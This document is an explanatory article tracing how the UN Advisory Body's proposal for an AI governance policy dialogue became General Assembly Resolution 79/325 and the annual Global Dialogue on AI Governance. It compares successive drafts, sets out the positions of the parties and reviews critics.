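# The UN Advisory Body's Proposal for a Policy Dialogue on AI Governance and the Global Dialogue That Followed

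## What did the UN Advisory Body propose, and why?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the rules, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The idea comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the 39 experts on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report recommended that states and other interested parties meet at the UN twice a year to compare their approaches to governing AI.

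Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, chaired the body. It published an interim report in December 2023 and collected reactions through 18 rounds of expert discussion, more than 250 written submissions and a survey of about 350 specialists on the risks they expected. It published the final report on 19 September 2024. The members described the report as a "majority consensus", so individual members may not endorse every point in it.

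The Advisory Body made seven proposals, all lighter than a new international agency for AI: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue on governance (Recommendation 2), an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its terms of reference had allowed for detailed recommendations on a new agency, but it did not recommend one. In its consultations, it had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and it thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce.

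### The 118 countries

Hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and statements of principle already existed by 2024, as the members acknowledged. What concerned them was who had taken part. They picked seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, each involving governments from more than one region:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
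- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a body that grew out of the G7 (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers on their "Hiroshima process" for advanced AI (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

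Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven initiatives. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 states in Africa, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one initiative, as had all but one in the Eastern European group.

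The seven-country figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the seven texts is a statement by G7 ministers, so no state outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, but it depends on the Advisory Body's exclusion of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and all purely regional efforts. The members also conceded in a footnote that the initiatives "are not always directly comparable", since some came from standing organisations and others from invitations among like-minded countries. The count gives the same weight to a seat in a group that spent two years drafting a treaty as to a signature on a summit declaration.

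Artigas and Manyika call the seven initiatives "a sample" in their op-ed for The Jordan Times, *Unlocking AI's potential for all* (2024). The United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), omits this caveat. A different sample would change the number of states that belong to none of the initiatives, but it would probably not close the gap between Western states (none of 29) and African states (48 of 54).

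### What Recommendation 2 asked for

The Advisory Body wanted a dialogue that was both "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder". Multi-stakeholder means open to companies, civil society, academics and technical experts as well as governments, and at the UN the word is contentious. The United States and other Western powers favour that model for digital rules, while China prefers one with governments in control, as Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for the development news site Devex. The recommendation gave the meeting four purposes:

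1. to share best practices on AI governance that foster development and respect human rights
2. to promote common understandings of how public and private developers and users put governance measures into practice, so as to improve international interoperability
3. to exchange information, on a voluntary basis, about serious AI incidents that strained or overwhelmed state agencies
4. to discuss the reports of the proposed scientific panel

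Interoperability is the degree to which different countries' AI rules can work together without conflict or duplicated effort. In civil aviation, for example, countries apply common safety standards, so an aircraft that takes off from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that fragmented AI governance and inconsistent standards were raising their costs.

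For sharing information about AI incidents, the members had in mind how states inform each other about nuclear safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency and about disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization. Those systems rest partly on treaty duties to notify, but Recommendation 2 relied on goodwill, and a government whose agencies have just failed to cope with an AI incident has obvious reasons not to disclose it. The members left the thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents to a later workshop.

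Most of the operating details were suggestions. At first, delegates could meet alongside existing UN meetings in New York (such as the General Assembly), in Geneva and in cities of the global South. One of the year's two meetings might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Each meeting would have one part for states to present their national approaches and another for technology companies and civil society to contribute. Attendance could be open to all member states or limited to a rotating, regionally balanced group, or the format could vary by agenda item. The Advisory Body thought a fixed arrangement would be unwise while the technology was changing so quickly.

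The Advisory Body suggested holding policy workshops alongside the formal sessions, on questions such as whether the most advanced models should be open-source and how competition law might apply to concentrated power among technology companies. Existing UN events, such as the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good meeting and the Internet Governance Forum, could host some of the wider discussion. The proposed AI office would support the dialogue and keep a repository of AI laws, policies and institutions from around the world for delegates to use. The first priority topic would be how different jurisdictions set risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

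### The argument for a UN venue

The powers of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, determine what the UN can do with such a meeting. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*, the Assembly can bind states on only a few matters, mostly internal ones such as the regular budget, elections to UN councils and the admission of new members. On other subjects its resolutions are recommendations. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, points out that these can reflect the weight of world opinion and prompt governments to act. So a resolution can create a dialogue and give it staff, but it cannot oblige a state to attend, report an incident or change a law.

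The most obvious reason for choosing the UN anyway is its universal membership. The Advisory Body noted that no existing UN process offered a standing, inclusive discussion of AI governance, and that the countries involved in invitation-only summits kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. Every state has a standing right to attend a UN meeting, but not every state has the staff or expertise to make use of that right, so the Advisory Body tied the dialogue to its proposals on training and funding.

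The Advisory Body also argued that the UN already has norms to build on, above all its Charter and the human rights treaties. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a state that has ratified a human rights treaty is bound by it at the OECD as much as at the UN. The UN does add a vocabulary that states outside the Western groupings have also accepted, which gives countries that agree on little else a starting point for talks.

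The case for a policy dialogue is strongest for contact between rival powers. The Advisory Body expected regular talks under predictable rules to build working relationships and lines of communication for use in a crisis. The rival powers would have to attend, but they would not need a binding text or even much agreement.

The claim about regulatory races is harder to support. In a race to the bottom, countries relax their safety rules to attract AI companies, and others follow so as not to lose out. The members wrote that collective action faces more pressure to give way to such races when membership is not universal. This reasoning is partly sound, because a company could avoid an agreement among twenty states by moving to a country outside it. But attending a meeting would not lead a country that profits from lax rules to tighten them.

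The Advisory Body cited two international regimes as models, and both have consequences for those who fall short. Aviation authorities can restrict access to their markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money-laundering, reviews its members' performance, and a bad review hurts a country's reputation. Recommendation 2 had no equivalent, so any effect on races would have to come slowly, through shared definitions or because governments would be uncomfortable defending a weak law in front of each other.

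The members compared the relationship between the scientific panel and the dialogue to that between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate. The scientific panel's annual survey of AI risks would similarly help set the dialogue's agenda. But the climate conferences bring together the parties to a treaty, who can make decisions under it, while none of the dialogue's four purposes involved making decisions.

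In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked July draft, Kerry (2024) also doubted the scientific half of the comparison. Climate scientists can base projections on a vast number of observations, while most of the data about AI is unknown outside a small circle of experts.

### Objections and answers

Some governments had objected while the proposal was being developed. In March 2024 the Advisory Body briefed member states on an earlier version, a high-level contact group that would meet once a year. A confidential American paper, which Lynch saw that April, called all proposals for new UN processes and panels "premature". US and other delegations thought a UN forum on AI governance could duplicate the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process dating from 2003. UN agencies with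 their own AI programmes also complained of overlap. The September text partly addressed these concerns by attaching the dialogue to existing meetings, but it also had the dialogue meet twice a year instead of once.

Kerry made the fullest case against the policy forum and the count behind it. Kerry argued that it made sense for the G7 to lead because AI had advanced furthest in its members, and because small like-minded groups move faster than 193 states with differing interests. Kerry also argued that the count left out other ways of taking part, such as G7 summits with African Union guests, a 53-nation group of supporters of the Hiroshima process, and the UNESCO recommendation. Kerry listed countries of the global South that were already involved, but several of them, including Argentina, Brazil, China and India, belong to the G20, so the Advisory Body had not counted them among the 118.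 The UNESCO recommendation is a stronger example, because every UN member took part in it.

Kerry's deeper worry was that a forum meant to "set the framework" for cooperation would drift into making global rules. The argument about speed is much stronger against a rule-making body than against one that only exchanges views, because two UN meetings a year do not stop the G7 from acting in between. The Advisory Body wrote in the final text that global governance of all aspects of AI is "impossible and undesirable, given States' diverging interests and priorities". But it kept the framework phrase, and suggested in a footnote that the dialogue could debate stricter measures, such as prohibitions on AI systems that nobody can contain or control. Kerry's suspicion therefore had some basis, although none of the four purposes gave the dialogue power over anyone.

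The members answered the point about G7 leadership by saying that selectivity is understandable while governance is young, but becomes a problem of fairness and effectiveness as it matures. Artigas had addressed duplication at a Geneva press conference two days before Kerry's commentary appeared, telling reporters that the Advisory Body was "not replacing" the work of UN agencies (transcript in United Nations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). Artigas said that each agency knew its own field, but AI cut across all of them, and the recommendations were about who should meet to solve the shared problems. Governments were free to adopt the recommendations or not. This is a fair reply to the agencies, but it does not address Kerry's claim that the OECD and the G7 were already doing the useful part.

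Civil society critics focused more on the report as a whole than on the dialogue. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) accepted a premise that Kerry rejected, that a patchwork of initiatives favours early starters and powerful actors, who know how to navigate it. But Timcke faulted the Advisory Body's members for leaving out weapons and for being too cautious about the economic power behind AI, which appeals to shared commitments were unlikely to shift.

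In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital warned that one central office, probably in New York, could be more closed to non-governmental groups than the scattered forums they already knew how to use. It also feared that piecemeal additions to a crowded field would attract too little support to matter. By the time it published the paper on 30 September, member states had already taken up the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted three days after the Advisory Body released its report.

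## How did the proposal become a General Assembly resolution?

In paragraph 56 of the Global Digital Compact, member states agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", in the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reproduces the paragraph. It set no frequency, agenda or outcome for the dialogue. States left these to a later negotiation on modalities, the UN's term for the practical rules on who takes part in a meeting, when, where and with what result.

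### The Advisory Body's influence on the Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* zero draft (the first full text in a negotiation) of 1 April 2024 included an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI released its final report more than five months later, and the Compact followed three days after that. In slides on its work, the Advisory Body listed the dialogue among the recommendations from its report that states had taken up, but the dates do not fit that account.

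The Advisory Body's earlier work is a more plausible influence. Its *Interim Report* of December 2023 listed 15 functions that international AI governance might need. One was to bring stakeholders together regularly to compare AI policies across countries, which the members thought the UN could set up within 6 to 12 months. They did not say what kind of forum should do this, and wrote that they were not yet proposing any single model. The Compact's zero draft shares other ideas with the interim report, including expert assessments of AI every six months and "horizon-scanning" for new risks.

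In May, Rev 1 of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", the closest match to the contact group in the Advisory Body's March briefing. The new group was an annual meeting of government experts, whereas the zero draft had also invited experts from companies, universities and civil society. The digital rights alliance AUDRi objected in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* that the group would mainly involve member states. Rev 2 of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, returned to a "Global Dialogue" but still described it as a meeting of member states, with other stakeholders supplying inputs. The adopted text made stakeholders participants again and dropped the word "annual".

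So the Advisory Body probably supplied some of the Compact's vocabulary and one version of the forum, but the commitment did not originate in its final report. None of these three drafts includes the twice-yearly meeting that Recommendation 2 asked for. The Compact's drafters may also have influenced the Advisory Body, since they were writing about a "dialogue" in April, a few weeks after that briefing. Paragraph 56 of the Compact does not credit the Advisory Body, but paragraph 63 credits it by name for the idea of a global fund for AI, so delegations knew at least some of its recommendations when they adopted the text.

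### From "at least once annually" to "annually"

General Assembly President Philemon Yang chose two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, to lead the second negotiation. According to Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, they received the task in November 2024. As Co-Facilitators, they consulted delegations, issued the drafts and looked for a text that nobody would block.

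The UN's calendar of the process, *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), lists five readings of the zero draft with member states and three of the first revision. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could send written submissions during three weeks in February and attend a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April. The calendar lists no later session for them, although the largest changes to the Dialogue came after 2 April.

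The Co-Facilitators first set out the options in the United Nations' *Elements Paper* (2025) of 28 February, suggesting that the Dialogue meet "at least once annually". This allowed for the two meetings a year that the Advisory Body had proposed. The Co-Facilitators changed the wording to "once annually" in the zero draft of 19 March, and every later version kept one meeting a year. The published drafts give no reason for the change.

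Another phrase from Recommendation 2 lasted slightly longer, until the zero draft, which described the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", almost exactly as the Advisory Body had. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business federation, warned in its comments on the draft that this could suggest separate discussions for governments and everyone else. It proposed returning to the Compact's wording, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", which the Co-Facilitators used from the first revision onwards. The ICC may have persuaded them, but states had already agreed to that phrase in 2024, so any delegation could have asked for it.

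In the first revision, on 15 May, the Co-Facilitators kept the Dialogue annual but briefly revived twice-yearly meetings for a different purpose. They added a "Plenary on AI", which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes as a subsidiary of the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year to discuss the work of the Scientific Panel, the expert body that the same resolution was to create. It would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members, and chosen the date and place of the next Dialogue. This would have given states a standing body on AI, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted governments and stakeholders to compare policies in the same forum.

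The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (Rev 2) of 4 June no longer included the Plenary on AI. The Co-Facilitators substituted one General Assembly session a year for the Plenary's exchanges with the Panel, then raised this to "up to twice" a year in Rev 3. The twice-yearly schedule that Recommendation 2 had proposed for the policy dialogue therefore remained only as an upper limit on the Panel's updates to states.

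### Paragraph 8: what should the Dialogue lead to?

From the zero draft onwards, each Dialogue was to end with a summary by its two Co-Chairs. Such a summary records what the Co-Chairs heard, and governments do not have to agree on its wording. Delegations disagreed about whether the discussions should also produce an outcome negotiated by governments. The Co-Facilitators changed their answer in each revision, and the clause containing it was paragraph 8 from Rev 2 onwards.

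| Version (2025) | Result beyond the Co-Chairs' summary | Who would lead the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | None | – |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A declaration adopted by the General Assembly | Co-Chairs of Dialogues held in New York |
| Rev 2, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the high-level review of the Compact | Not specified |
| Rev 3, 24 June | A separate resolution on AI governance, before the review | Two new co-facilitators |
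| Rev 4, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by stakeholders | Co-facilitators of the review |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |

The version in Rev 1 was the most ambitious in one respect, because it could have led to a new declaration each time the Dialogue met in New York. Under Rev 2, states would have dealt with AI only once, as one chapter in the General Assembly's review of the whole Compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

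The Co-Facilitators then moved back towards a text devoted to AI. In the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (Rev 3), they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two people to lead consultations on a separate resolution, which the Assembly would adopt before the review. The resolution would have been no more binding than other Assembly resolutions on such subjects, but governments would have had to agree on its wording line by line. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that this idea was contentious but does not name the governments on either side.

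The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (Rev 4) replaced the separate resolution with a declaration reflecting "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". Governments would still have negotiated it, and companies, researchers and civil society groups could then have endorsed it, as drafts of the Compact had similarly invited them to do. Endorsement would not have given these groups a role in the negotiation.

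The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the text of Resolution 79/325, contains the final version. The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in 2027, and its Co-Chairs are to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". They must take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. The result will be used in the high-level review and "further discussions".

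The resolution replaced Rev 4's "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped both the declaration and the option to endorse it. But it still uses the verb "agree", and an agreement requires more of governments than a Co-Chairs' summary does. The resolution does not specify what form an agreement should take, so the Co-Chairs could present a few shared sentences or a long document that resembles a declaration but isn't called one. This vagueness probably helped the text pass, because governments that wanted a substantial result and governments that wanted none could both accept it. Because the question is still open, they will have the same argument again in 2027.

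### The silence procedure

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out Rev 2 on 4 June and told delegations that they intended to move to a silence procedure soon. In this procedure, a common way to close a UN negotiation, the diplomats in charge circulate a text with a deadline. If no delegation objects in time, they treat the text as agreed and send it for formal adoption. This suits governments that will accept a compromise but do not want to defend it. An objection "breaks" the silence and usually reopens the talks, so a single delegation can hold up the text, although the General Assembly does not need unanimity and can always vote.

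The Co-Facilitators issued another revision before they tried the silence procedure. In a letter of 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed Rev 4 under silence, giving member states until 1 p.m. the next day to object.

The adopted resolution differs in substance from Rev 4 on two matters, paragraph 8 and how the Scientific Panel's 40 members are chosen. Under Rev 3, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The Co-Facilitators removed this provision in Rev 4, but the resolution includes it. In Rev 4 they also replaced a limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation, and the resolution includes both limits.

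These changes make it very likely that at least one delegation broke the silence, since the Co-Facilitators had called the text final and had no other obvious reason to reopen it. But the UN's calendar ends at Rev 4, and neither the Group of 77's statement at the adoption nor the UN's summary of the meeting names an objector.

### What each side wanted

The developing countries' positions are the easiest to compare with the drafts. More than 130 of these countries negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, and Kenya represented them in these talks. In a statement Iraq delivered when the resolution was adopted, the Group of 77 (2025) put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The group had also pressed for a meaningful part in nominations, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a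 strong intergovernmental framework, and named national sovereignty among its principles.

The group got much of what it wanted. Rev 2 mentioned capacity-building in the Dialogue's list of topics only as "capacity gaps". In Rev 3 the Co-Facilitators expanded that item to cover access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and added a separate paragraph on help from UN agencies. The return of state nominations after Rev 4 also matches the group's demands. The group did less well on the outcome of the Dialogue, since "common understandings" are hardly a clear result. No published source shows which of these passages the group drafted, or whether it was responsible for the separate resolution in Rev 3.

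Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the General Assembly that the EU's priorities were the Panel's scientific independence and stakeholder participation in the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In Rev 3, the Co-Facilitators made the text stricter on independence by requiring candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which Rev 2 had only encouraged. The EU's and the Group of 77's aims on appointments conflicted, because giving governments more weight in choosing experts makes it harder to show that the experts are independent. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends the Panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them.

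Industry's main concern was that the UN would duplicate existing work. The ICC asked whether the Dialogue was meant to complement or replace the AI summits that began in the United Kingdom in 2023. It wanted the Dialogue linked to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, as well as to UN bodies. It also supported non-binding outcomes, so that participants could exchange experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Much of the argument over paragraph 8 was about this issue, and the removal of the declaration matched the ICC's position. Its other requests had less effect. The resolution mentions neither the OECD nor the summits, and its list of topics omits intellectual property, which the ICC wanted on the agenda.

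Civil society groups had concentrated on human rights and their own participation. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), Global Partners Digital welcomed human rights as a principle that applied throughout the Compact. In the resolution, human rights are one of seven topics for the Dialogue. Stakeholders may attend and contribute, which is more than the contact group of May 2024 would have allowed, but only governments will agree on the common understandings.

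Successive drafts of the resolution excluded military AI more explicitly. Timcke had already criticised the Advisory Body for leaving out weapons. In Rev 2, the Co-Facilitators mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. In Rev 3 they applied the limit to the resolution itself, and in Rev 4 they extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Civil society groups that want to raise autonomous weapons therefore have to do so elsewhere. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the stricter wording.

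On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Rahimi-Midani's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (2025) calls this a consensus of all 193 member states. In UN practice, consensus means only that no delegation asked for a vote, and governments can have many reasons for not asking. The UN's summary of the meeting records no US statement on the AI text, although the United States asked for a vote on another resolution that day and cast the only vote against it.

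Six months later, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). This was a much stronger objection than the one in the American paper of 2024, which had called such proposals premature. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

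## What does the resolution create, and what did it leave out of the proposal?

In Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue as a platform for governments and stakeholders to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. It also gave the discussions a development aim: they should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and help close digital divides between and within countries. The resolution lists seven topics:

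1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
2. capacity gaps, including developing countries' access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing
3. AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
4. the interoperability and compatibility of approaches to AI governance
5. human rights
6. transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law
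7. open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" introduces the list, so delegates can raise other subjects too, except military AI.

### How a session works

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that was the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. In 2027 it will be a UN forum on science, technology and innovation, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives the dates as 3–4 May. Every session has a multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions.

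The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, who choose the main topics and write the summary. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the seven topics became four clusters for 2026, and interoperability shared a cluster with AI safety. Governments do not negotiate the summary, and Global Partners Digital thinks this reduces its political weight. The 2027 Co-Chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings", the compromise that settled the dispute over paragraph 8.

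The Scientific Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could report that safety tests miss certain failures, but it should not tell governments to require better tests. The Panel's co-chairs discuss its work with member states in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs do not have to choose topics that follow from the Panel's report.

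The resolution provides no new money. The Secretary-General has to support the Dialogue and the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies, foundations and other donors may make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries, and these contributions must be public.

The General Assembly may decide at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact whether the arrangement continues. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion at a July 2026 forum, where participants understood this to mean that the Dialogue would meet only once more, while the Panel has a three-year term. The resolution itself sets no end date for the annual meetings, but it names no host event after 2027, so a third session would probably need a further decision.

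### Comparison with Recommendation 2

The table includes some details that the Advisory Body only suggested, as well as the four purposes it formally recommended.

| Feature | Recommendation 2 and its suggested design | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Two meetings a year | One a year, up to two days | Weakened |
| Opportunities and risks | Possibly one meeting on each | No split; Co-Chairs choose topics | Dropped |
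| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of serious cases | No provision | Dropped |
| Common understandings | On putting governance measures into practice | On priority areas, through consultations in 2027 | Kept, with a different purpose |
| Scientific panel's report | Discussion "as appropriate"; risk survey helps shape the agenda | Presentation every year; no formal effect on the agenda | Presentation kept, agenda link weakened |
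| Human rights | Part of the first purpose, sharing best practices | One of seven topics | Weakened |
| Stakeholders | Part of each session, plus workshops | Part of each session; input to common understandings | Mostly kept |
| Military AI | Possible contribution from the UN disarmament office | Outside the mandate | Dropped |
| Secretariat | A small, dedicated AI office | Existing UN staff and voluntary funding | Weakened |
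| Repository | AI laws, policies and institutions worldwide | No provision | Dropped |
| Open-source models | Possible workshop on limits for the most advanced AI | Development of open models as a topic | Added, with a different emphasis |
| High-performance computing | Left to other recommendations | Part of the topic on capacity gaps | Added |
| Digital divides | Left mainly to other recommendations | Part of the Dialogue's overall purpose | Added |

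Incident sharing is the only one of the proposal's four purposes with no counterpart in the resolution. A government can still describe an incident in a speech, but there is no agenda item for it, and governments have not agreed on what to report.

The proposal and the resolution use the phrase "common understandings" differently. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used it for understandings about how developers and users apply governance measures. The resolution calls for governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. That could produce a more important document than anything in Recommendation 2, but governments could agree on priorities without making their rules any more compatible.

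The Advisory Body wanted the practices that countries share to further the "respect, protection and fulfilment" of all human rights. This would have given delegates a reason to ask about rights whenever a government presented its policies. They can still ask under the resolution, but delegates in a session on computing power or open models could easily leave rights to another session. The resolution also replaces "fulfilment", which in human rights law implies active steps by the state, with the vaguer "promotion".

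The Advisory Body wanted to discuss limits on the openness of AI models, whereas the resolution puts the development of open-source models on the agenda. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) welcome the clause but warn that open models without safeguards could increase vulnerabilities. Delegates can raise that risk under the topic of safe AI, but the resolution does not connect that topic to open models.

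The Advisory Body had covered computing power and digital divides in its other proposals. Bringing them into the Dialogue gives poorer countries a better reason to attend, but it also means covering more subjects in fewer meetings. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, questions whether one initiative can pursue both good safety rules and a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. The two aims overlap, since a regulator without technical staff cannot check a safety claim. But money for computing equipment does little for safety by itself, and two days may be too short to cover both subjects properly.

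The Advisory Body had only suggested, in a footnote, that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could contribute on regulating AI in military systems. The resolution excludes military AI altogether. Governments discuss it elsewhere at the UN. In November 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, for a draft resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, according to a UN budget document. The same model can write software for a hospital and for an army, and the exclusion is harder to apply to technology with both civilian and military uses, as Chatham House pointed out in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

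Companies and civil society groups kept a place in the meeting, but Global Partners Digital rates the process only "partly open" because they face moderate barriers to taking part. They also have no say in the final common understandings. This fits a pattern that Natorski (2025) describes across AI diplomacy in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in which many kinds of organisation take part but states keep the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating.

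Because the resolution leaves out meetings in the global South, some participants could face financial, travel and visa barriers, as Chatham House warned in 2025. The resolution encourages travel support, which would help with the financial and travel barriers if donors provide it.

### An invented example

Suppose a faulty update to an AI fraud detector freezes several million bank accounts in five countries on 1 June 2027, including some that receive pensions. The banks take nine days to reverse the errors, and the national regulators cannot handle the complaints. The government of one of the five, a small developing country, wants other countries to learn from the failure.

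Neither Recommendation 2 nor the resolution would help during those nine days, because neither includes a hotline or emergency team. The government would have to contact the developer, the banks and its neighbours directly.

Under Recommendation 2, the year's second meeting might have taken place alongside the General Assembly in late September, less than four months after the failure. The government could have presented the case there, since one of the dialogue's purposes covered such incidents. If an earlier workshop had agreed on reporting thresholds, officials would have known whether the case qualified. States might have discussed any sensitive details in a smaller group, which the Advisory Body's flexible format allowed. The AI office could have used its repository to compare the five countries' banking rules, and the scientific panel could have issued a special report on the new risk.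 All of this would have been voluntary, so the other four governments could have said nothing.

Under the resolution, the 2027 Dialogue would have ended four weeks before the failure. If the General Assembly continues the Dialogue and the next session returns to Geneva in July, the government would wait about thirteen months for it. It could then speak in the governmental segment or ask the new Co-Chairs to make incidents a main topic. Before that, it could raise the case when the Panel's co-chairs meet the General Assembly, or during the high-level review. The Panel could also decide to write a thematic brief. The government would have to persuade someone to use any of these options for incident reporting.

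If the accounts had frozen in February 2027, the government would have waited only three months. It could also have pressed for the common understandings to include a sentence on incident reporting, an opportunity that Recommendation 2 did not offer. But if investigators had traced the failure to a foreign army's AI tool, the Dialogue would have been the wrong forum whichever month the accounts froze.

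### Criticisms and replies

Chatham House judged in 2025 that the new bodies would be "mostly powerless" because they cannot enforce anything. Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the difficulty now is getting governments and companies to act. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for AI companies and governments.

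This describes the Dialogue fairly, but the negotiators did not remove any power that the Advisory Body had proposed. The more realistic question is whether talks can change what governments do voluntarily. Chatham House answered its own criticism by noting that nonbinding norms can still be powerful.

AEI doubts this, arguing that any resolutions will be ineffective if the United States or China does not take part or comply. That is probably right for limits on the most advanced AI systems, since companies in those two countries build most of them, but it is less convincing for interoperability. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN cannot constrain either power, but argues that other countries could still agree on shared terms and comparable risk categories. A software company in Chile that sells to Kenya would save money if both countries accepted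 the same safety documents, whatever the US government decided.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) want the Dialogue to negotiate a "roadmap" within 24 months, with six annexes that include a framework for testing advanced models and a system for making national rules compatible. Their paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, would answer the complaint that the Dialogue only produces discussion, but its plan goes well beyond the resolution. Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", and it has a mandate to seek agreement only on the common understandings. The General Assembly would probably have to expand that mandate first.

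The criticism about money is harder to answer. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies shares the secretariat work with the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's executive office. It had "only a handful of posts secured" when Mishra and Manger wrote in September 2025. Voluntary funding can fill gaps, but some of it may come from technology companies with an interest in the discussions. Contributions must be published, so outsiders can see who paid, but companies are still free to contribute, which is why Mishra and Manger called for clear criteria for vetting donors. Holding sessions alongside existing events saves money on the meeting, but staff still have to prepare it and follow up.

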